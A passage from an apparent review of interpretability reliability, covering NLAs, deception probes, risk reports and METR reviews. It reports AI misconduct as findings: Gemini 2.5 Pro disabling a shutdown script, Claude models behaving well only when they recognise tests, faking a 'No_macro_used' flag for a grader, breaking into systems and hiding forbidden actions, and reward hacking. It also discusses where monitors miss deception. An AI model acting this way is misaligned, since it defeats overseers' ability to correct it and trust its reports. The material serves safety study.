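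The table allows a rough comparison of these explanations. The lack of known correct answers affects every row, so it can't explain why some premises were exposed sooner than others. The three exposed within about a year all came with a formula or a measured effect that led to a clear prediction, such as that if tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best there. The two that lasted six years relied heavily on striking examples and on people's judgement of what a neuron meant. This suggests that persuasive stories and vague claims did the most to delay testing. The evidence is weak, though, because there are only ten cases and the three quick ones are all recent.

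### The comparison with psychology

Psychologists also discovered that they had trusted many unreliable findings. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration reported repeating 100 published psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97% had found a statistically significant effect, compared with 36% of the repeats. Reformers encouraged researchers to register their hypotheses and analyses in advance. Some journals also began to accept studies based on their plans, before anyone knew the results. In 2021, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens found that 96% of a sample of ordinary psychology papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of papers accepted in advance.

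Similar reforms would help with some problems in interpretability. A team that registered its threshold for matching two features couldn't later switch to one that made its results look better, and journals that accepted studies based on their plans would publish more negative results.

But most of the failures in the table were wrong conclusions drawn from results that replicate. Anyone who repeats the early experiments with guided backpropagation, for example, will get the same sharp images. Registering the analysis in advance wouldn't have helped a team that planned from the start to judge the images by eye. A rule that every paper must include a suitable null model would have helped more. It would also be easier to follow than psychology's reforms, since researchers can rerun the same network on the same input as often as they like.

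### A flawed foundation or ordinary self-correction

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott think the failures have a common cause. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they list methods that caused excitement and then disappointed, and call the returns "roughly nonexistent". In one of their examples, a 2023 study of the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, researchers took months to find a group of components involved in one task, and these worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

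Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that neural networks are complex systems, like the weather, whose behaviour comes from vast numbers of weak interactions. They don't expect anyone to understand a network by following every neuron, just as meteorologists don't follow every molecule. In their view, an explanation that a person could grasp would have to compress terabytes of weights into about a paragraph, and would lose the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They prefer representation engineering, a method Hendrycks helped to develop, which studies and changes patterns of activity across many neurons.

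Their point about unusual cases fits the evidence that SAEs find common features more reliably than rare ones. The argument about compression is less convincing, because a safety team rarely needs to explain a whole model at once. A team might ask whether a chatbot uses the user's age when it refuses a request, and the answer could be one sentence long however large the chatbot is.

The AI Frontiers essay also generalizes from guided backpropagation's failure to saliency maps as a whole, although the plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed the same tests. The alternative it recommends, changing a pattern of activity to make a model more honest, is also subject to the problems in the table because it is an intervention and needs the same checks as any other intervention.

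Chris Potts of Stanford University sees the setbacks as a normal part of research. In 2026 Potts wrote that interpretability researchers do more hand-wringing over their methods and minor setbacks than people in any other area of AI, because they are still working out their goals, but that their field is in no worse shape. Potts compared it with post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a finished product. Researchers there learned that contaminated data might explain some apparent breakthroughs, and carried on without declaring a crisis. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts treats sceptics' doubts as a reason to look for better theories and to work on problems that matter, not only toy ones.

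The table partly supports this view, since researchers published all the challenges, including one by a researcher who had made a famous claim. But Potts also says the process worked poorly for SAEs. Much of the field adopted them without a record of success, and negative results changed few minds until influential insiders began to agree. (Potts has a stake in this, as a co-author of both a competing method and a benchmark on which SAEs did badly.) The comparison with post-training isn't very reassuring either. If a post-training method fails, users may notice that the model is worse, but they won't notice that a safety team has misread its activations.

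### Google DeepMind's turn to useful tasks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team learned to judge methods by whether they are useful. It had been aiming to reverse-engineer networks completely. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that the team now chose problems for their importance to safety and measured progress on proxy tasks, which are tests on today's models that stand in for the real goal.

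Their main evidence was their own work on SAEs. They had spent much of 2024 judging SAEs by how well they reconstructed activations from few features, but nobody knew how low the error had to be for an SAE to be useful. They learned much more by testing practical predictions. For example, they expected a classifier built on a few SAE features to work better than other classifiers on unfamiliar data, but this turned out to be mostly false. They still think SAEs are powerful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but they cut back their SAE research because the benefits didn't justify the field's level of investment.

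They also recommend trying the simplest methods first. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. They read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to say that shutting down took absolute precedence, the model always complied.

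Their example of interpretability at its most useful is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests, but it had become better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Jack Lindsey's team found a direction associated with this recognition and subtracted it from the activations, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simpler method.

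Even this success depends on the assumption that the subtraction removed the model's suspicion of a test without making the model behave worse in other ways. Otherwise, the 8% isn't a fair estimate of how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. ROME's edits also showed that success on a task doesn't confirm the explanation behind it.

Nanda and colleagues accept that a proxy can mislead. They describe a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss strategic deception. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues further that competing with methods that don't look inside the model favours whatever beats them, not whatever improves understanding. Another critic objected that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's discoveries. The DeepMind team agrees that some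 researchers should follow their curiosity but thinks too many already do.

Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, summarises Nanda as thinking that the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability is "probably dead". The team itself writes, more cautiously, that complete reverse-engineering still seems far out of reach but that more time and investment might change this.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

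Anthropic was publicly more optimistic in 2025. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that looking inside models might make it possible to block all jailbreaks systematically. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions.)

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had also changed direction. Its main aim had been to understand networks fully by dividing them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year, it had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It had also begun research that describes models at different levels of abstraction.

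Lindsey's reasons concern what safety work now requires, and are not an admission that the earlier agenda failed. One is that Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know why a model acted as it did, and its activations may contain evidence that its outputs don't.

Another reason is that developers may become less able to find problems by reading what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This also limits where the advice to try the simplest method first applies. Reading Gemini's reasoning worked because the model had written down the relevant part, and the DeepMind team confirmed its explanation by changing the prompt.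 When a model writes down less, investigators will depend more on its activations and on the assumptions needed to interpret them.

The two teams still work differently. Nanda and colleagues recommend exploring for a limited period, ideally with signs of progress within two weeks, and then testing on a practical task. They report that Lindsey finds such tasks useful for checking a final result but not very helpful during the research, and is wary of focusing on them too much. Lindsey's team usually starts with a puzzling behaviour and tries many methods until it understands what is happening.

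## Deciding how much a safety decision may rest on the result

AI companies now cite interpretability results when they explain why a model is safe enough to release. An error that would mostly waste other researchers' time in a paper could lead a company to release a dangerous model. The people making that decision need to know how far they can rely on each result.

### Where interpretability enters a decision

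Developers describe a new model and their tests of it in a system card. Some also publish risk reports, which argue that the chance of a catastrophe is low. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) breaks its argument into numbered claims, one of which is that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. It supports this claim with four lines of evidence. The report says that experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment, in which staff test and investigate the models, make such misalignment "unlikely". It says that experience with deliberately bad training and a review of how the company trained these models make it "somewhat unlikely".

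Concluding "very unlikely" from there requires that the four lines don't all fail for the same reason. If a model recognises tests and behaves well only in them, the alignment assessment will miss the problem, and the assessments of earlier models may miss it too. The report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Interpretability results enter safety decisions mainly through the alignment assessment. For example, researchers subtracted the direction for recognising tests from Claude Sonnet 4.5. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also used natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which turn activations into text. In one transcript, Mythos Preview used a macro despite instructions not to, and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. This was visible in the code, but the NLA's text added a motive by describing the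 variable as a trick to mislead a grader. The code alone can't show whether the model was careless or deceptive, and the two need different treatment.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists three kinds of measurement: fixed sets of tests, monitoring, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. Interpretability isn't one of the three, although auditors could use it.

### How natural language autoencoders work

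To explain an activation vector *h*, from one layer at one token, an NLA's two copies of the model go through these steps:

1. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives a fixed prompt in which *h* takes the place of one token's embedding. It writes four or five snippets of text.
2. The second copy, the reconstructor, has only the layers up to the one that produced *h*. It reads the text, without seeing *h*, and outputs a vector *ĥ*.
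3. During training, the reconstructor learns to bring *ĥ* closer to *h*, and the verbaliser gets a higher reward for text that leads to a closer match.

Researchers score the result by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Here *h̄* is the average activation, so a system that always outputs the average scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

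This objective doesn't reward truth or readability, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the score kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained the verbaliser to imitate summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, and later penalised it for drifting too far from the result of that training. To get the summaries, they prompted Claude to read a passage and describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end.

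So the verbaliser learned to write text that sounds like a report of a model's thoughts before anyone rewarded it for reconstructing an activation, and its tone is no evidence that it is right. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases. Anthropic's public announcement was less careful and presented NLAs as a method that "does speak for itself".

### How Anthropic corroborated its findings

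In the most convincing case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one transcript that ended in Russian, the NLA's text mentioned Russian long before the reply did, and before any plausible cue in the prompt. The investigators guessed that the training data contained prompts translated into English but paired with replies still in the original language. They later found such data, and that finding holds even if the NLA's text was right only by luck.

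In another case, the investigators rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's text suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand, and attribution graphs, which estimate how SAE features affect an output, supported this. The text also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the investigators concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. Another reader might have drawn a harsher conclusion from the same text.

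They also intervened on the model. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they changed the NLA's text to be about a mouse, reconstructed vectors from both versions, and added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations. This worked about half the time, and some of the completions were odd. In what they call a more precise test, they replaced the activation outright with the one reconstructed from the edited text. This didn't change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently in the older Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

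The finding with the most bearing on safety is that Opus 4.6 seemed to recognise tests without saying so. For each transcript, the investigators picked 50 random tokens from the model's replies and counted the transcript as "aware" if the NLA's text for any of them referred to a test. More than 5% of transcripts were aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced any suspicion. They then changed conditions that should affect the model's suspicion:

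| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Real use instead of a test | Low but not zero; 2 of 50 coding transcripts counted as aware |
| Adding or subtracting a direction for "this is a test" | Rose or fell as predicted on all six evaluations |
| Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic | Equal or lower on all 11 evaluations, though several differences were within noise |

The 5% cutoff is less safe than it looks. With 50 tokens checked per transcript, a false reading on one token in 1,000 would make about 5% of transcripts count as aware. The sample is also small, so a result of 2 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. Only the evaluations far above 5% are good evidence.

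Finally, they tested NLAs on a model whose hidden motive they already knew. Other researchers had trained it to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores its answers, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI agent equipped with an NLA could find this root cause of the model's behavior without seeing the training data. SAEs didn't reliably help.

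### The premises that remain untested

In the last section's example, the verbaliser wrote "harbour" as a private code for suspecting a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for codes by paraphrasing the text, shuffling its points and translating it into French. These changes lowered the score only slightly, so a code that depends on exact wording is unlikely. A code that depends on meaning could still exist, because the French translation would still mention a harbour.

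A second premise is that the verbaliser reports only what is in the activation, but it clearly adds guesses too. Given an activation from a text about Korean historical records, it named a source that the text didn't mention. Such errors were common, and further training didn't make them rarer. General themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. But the investigators could check only claims about the model's input text. Applying these rules of thumb to claims about the model's thoughts assumes that errors there follow the same pattern.

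The hidden-flaw test has a related weakness. The verbaliser started as a copy of the model it was explaining, so its weights contained knowledge of the flaws. Its descriptions of the flaws might have come from those weights rather than from the activation. A simple control would be to give it activations from a normal model and check whether its output still mentioned the flaws.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) objects more generally that good reconstruction shows a text contains enough information to identify an activation, but the text may still be wrong about what the activation does. The paper applies this to evaluation awareness. The results show that some internal state differs between tests and real use, but that state could represent artificial prompts or a benchmark's format and still respond to the same changes in the same way.

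This is mostly right. The two coding transcripts that counted as aware were conversations about designing evaluations, so the measure can respond to the topic of testing when the model isn't under test. If researchers add a direction for "this is a test" and the NLA then mentions tests, they have shown only that the NLA can read that direction. The direction may not have been there before they added it. Anthropic did include real conversations that users had filled with harmful requests, which resemble safety tests, and awareness was low there too. That is evidence against the NLA responding only to harmful topics, but it could still be responding to format. Real conversations in which students paste in exam questions would be a good test of that.

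For some decisions, the distinction doesn't matter. If a model behaves well only when a prompt looks like a benchmark, its test results are misleading whether or not it "believes" anything. But then the investigators have to show that the state changes the model's behaviour, which they can't do with the NLA's text.

NLAs can fail to mention things that are present in the model. On a test of whether Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, the model voiced suspicion more often than the NLA detected it. The NLA found no sign of it even at tokens right next to the model's own statement. In the hidden-flaw model, NLAs trained on a later layer never mentioned the scoring system, although they mentioned some of the individual biases.

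### Tests by other teams

The strongest evidence for Šekrst and Geld's point in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, a 2026 paper on using these autoencoders as monitors, comes from Chalnev, who independently invented a similar method. Chalnev's descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. A fingerprint similarly identifies a person without describing them.

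Other researchers have built tests with known answers. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) fills in the blanks of a fixed story or marketplace scene, so the researchers can calculate what an activation should contain. Some blanks come after the point where they read the activation, so any claim about those blanks has to be a guess. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) follows Anthropic's recipe on an open model, Qwen3-8B, and tests for things the model may have inferred but wouldn't normally say, such as an essay writer's native language.

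In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used models that other researchers had trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from the retrained model's and turned the difference into text with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which recovered the word for most of the models. This result is encouraging because an NLA trained for the original model has no secret word in its own weights to recall.

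The Jacobian lens is a simpler way to read activations as words. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, which record how later parts of the model respond to small changes in an activation. Researchers average these tables over many tokens to get one linear map for each layer, then use the map to list the words an activation points towards. Because the map is linear, it can't generate a plausible story as a verbaliser can. But averaging can distort the map. If the derivative is 2 at three tokens and −10 at a fourth, noisy one, the average is −1, which has the wrong sign for three of the four tokens.

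Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report a version called the J++ lens that reduces this problem. It sorts activations into clusters, fits a map to each, and combines the maps using learned weights that mostly discard the bad clusters. It also filters out words considered spurious. In their own evaluations, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens. They ask readers to treat the work as they would preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. Filtering makes any lens's output look cleaner, so an outside test should apply the same filter to a network with random weights.

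### Deception probes

Each NLA description takes about 500 tokens to write, so it is impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. A linear probe uses far less compute, so it is a more realistic way to monitor everything a model does.

In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B using simple examples, such as statements the model made after being told to be honest or dishonest. They then tested the probes on more realistic deception, including a model that hid its insider trading and one that deliberately did badly on a safety test. The probes scored between 0.96 and 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the threshold was set so that the probes flagged 1% of ordinary chat answers, they caught 95–99% of the deceptive answers. The researchers still considered this insufficient for a robust defence.

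Later that year, Smith, Chughtai (who had also worked on the probes) and Nanda argued that nobody has the examples needed to evaluate a deception detector properly. Strategic deception means trying to make someone believe something false, so labelling an answer as deceptive requires knowing what the model believes and intends. A model that lies on instruction may only be role-playing, and one that gives a false answer may be mistaken. To label the examples, researchers therefore have to assume what the detector is supposed to determine. The three considered several workarounds and found them useful but not enough.

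Kretschmar and colleagues tested how well lie detectors carry over to new settings, using tens of thousands of honest and dishonest answers from four open models. The detectors systematically missed some kinds of lies, especially those that no one could identify from the transcript alone, which is where a probe would be most useful.

### What an alarm is worth

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms if deception is rare. If 10 of 10,000 transcripts are deceptive, a probe that catches 90% of deceptive transcripts and raises a false alarm on 1% of honest ones will flag about 9 deceptive transcripts and 100 honest ones.

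| | Transcripts | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 10 | 9 |
| Honest | 9,990 | about 100 |

Only about 8% of the alarms are real (9 out of 109). The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half of them to be real. The probe is still useful, because people can read 109 transcripts much more easily than 10,000.

Anthropic has done something similar without a probe. In 2026, Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests that had accidentally given them internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for further cases. A first scan flagged 9.2 million (1.9%) for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as serious.

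An earlier search missed the fourth incident because it left out a set of transcripts from runs that turned out to have internet access, so no improvement to the detector would have caught it.

### What silence is worth

An argument from silence is harder, because the silent probe discussed earlier needs at least five premises. Suppose the people deciding start with a 10% chance that a model deceives, and the probe has the same error rates as before. If *m* is the chance that the probe stays silent when the model deceives, then

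chance of deception after silence = 0.1*m* / (0.1*m* + 0.9 × 0.99)

If the premises hold, *m* is 0.1 and the answer is about 1.1%. Suppose instead that there is a 30% chance that a premise fails, and that if one does, the probe flags deceptive answers no more often than honest ones. Then *m* = 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.99 = 0.367, and the answer is about 4.0%.

| Chance that the premises fail | Chance of deception after silence |
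|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 2.1% |
| 30% | 4.0% |
| 41% | 5.0% |
| 100% | 10% |

The 41% row uses the earlier example of five independent premises at 90% each.

Running the same probe again doesn't help much. If the premises have a 30% chance of failing, a second silent test lowers the figure from 4.0% to 3.3%, and more silent tests can't bring it below 3.2%. Testing the premises helps more. If that reduces their chance of failing to 10%, a single silent test gives 2.1%.

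The calculation also assumes that a deceptive model would deceive during the test. If the model recognises the test and answers honestly, the probe correctly detects no deception, and the developer learns nothing about how the model behaves elsewhere.

### What METR made of the evidence

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk arguments. In March, METR (2026) reviewed the report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers. It disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, given that the model might recognise tests. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a different argument, about the risk that AI would automate research. It agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing response as a "no". If METR had only had the report,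 it would probably have rejected the conclusion, but by then there was other evidence that the model couldn't do such research.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reached a similar verdict for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, as Anthropic had said. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

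The review was fairly brief, and METR based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages, but METR says that the company removed nothing and that no conclusions changed.

A safety conclusion that depends on a model's limited capabilities stops holding as models improve. Unless the evidence about alignment gets better, the same methods will support a weaker conclusion about the next model. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that good scores on alignment benchmarks may only show that the models learned to game the benchmarks during training.

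### A rule for grading results

One way to decide how far to rely on a result is to give each claim one of three grades. Each grade requires the checks for the grades before it.

| Grade | What it can justify | Checks required |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | An investigation | Write down the claim and what would count against it |
| Supporting evidence | More or less confidence, alongside other evidence | Run a null model. Confirm the claim with a method that doesn't share its weakest premise. Intervene if the claim is about what the model uses. Measure misses if it relies on silence. |
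| Sole basis | A decision that nothing else supports | Test every premise on this version of the model, in conditions like real use. Have an outside team repeat the work. Calculate the remaining risk, including the chance that a premise fails. Set a date to repeat the checks. |

The grade applies to each claim, not to the method that produced it. The NLA's text about Russian was a lead, and once the investigators had found the faulty data, they no longer needed the text. The claim that some internal state separates tests from real use comes close to supporting evidence because Anthropic tested it in several ways, but it still needs a null model and the control with exam questions. The claim that Opus 4.6 believes it is being tested is still a lead. The claim that there was no deception because the NLA's text didn't mention any should get no grade, since NLA text has omitted suspicions that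 the model stated openly.

The grade a decision needs depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do. A single lead can justify delaying a release for a week, because at worst the developer loses that week. Releasing a model because a probe flagged nothing would need the highest grade. Suppose that releasing a deceptive model would do 50 times as much harm as a delay. If the chance of deception is 1.1%, the expected harm of release is 0.55 times the harm of a delay, so the developer should release the model. But the 30% doubt about the premises raises that chance to 4.0%, which makes the expected harm of release twice that of a delay, so the developer should wait.

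### Acting on imperfect evidence

No current method can show that a model isn't deceptive. A developer that waited for such a method would have to make safety decisions without interpretability, relying on behavioural tests and the model's written reasoning. Both also rest on assumptions. Behavioural tests assume that the model acts the same way when it isn't being tested, which the results for Sonnet 4.5 make doubtful.

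Models' written reasoning also reveals less than it used to, as Lindsey reported, and training can make it less honest. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points to a section of the August report about training in which grading had put pressure on models' written reasoning. A model whose grader penalises suspicious reasoning may learn to omit the suspicious parts but still act the same way.

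Under these conditions, even a weak signal from the activations is useful, provided it doesn't fail for the same reasons as the other evidence. If behavioural tests miss 20% of deceptive models, a probe misses 50%, and their misses are independent, the two together miss 10%. If the probe misses every model that the tests miss, the two together still miss 20%. The rule therefore requires a second method with a different weakest premise.

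The main objection to using imperfect evidence is that it creates false confidence. A company with a deception probe might monitor less closely, or release a model it would otherwise have held back. This risk is serious because it is much easier to report that a probe raised no alarm than to report the five premises behind that result. A developer can reduce the risk by deciding in advance to use the probe only to add precautions, never to remove them, until it has passed the checks for the highest grade. The developer could run a probe that takes little compute on every transcript, use an NLA on the hundred or so that raise an alarm, and give investigators the NLA's text as a list of things to check. If the probe turns out to be useless, the company will have wasted some of its investigators' time but kept every other safeguard.
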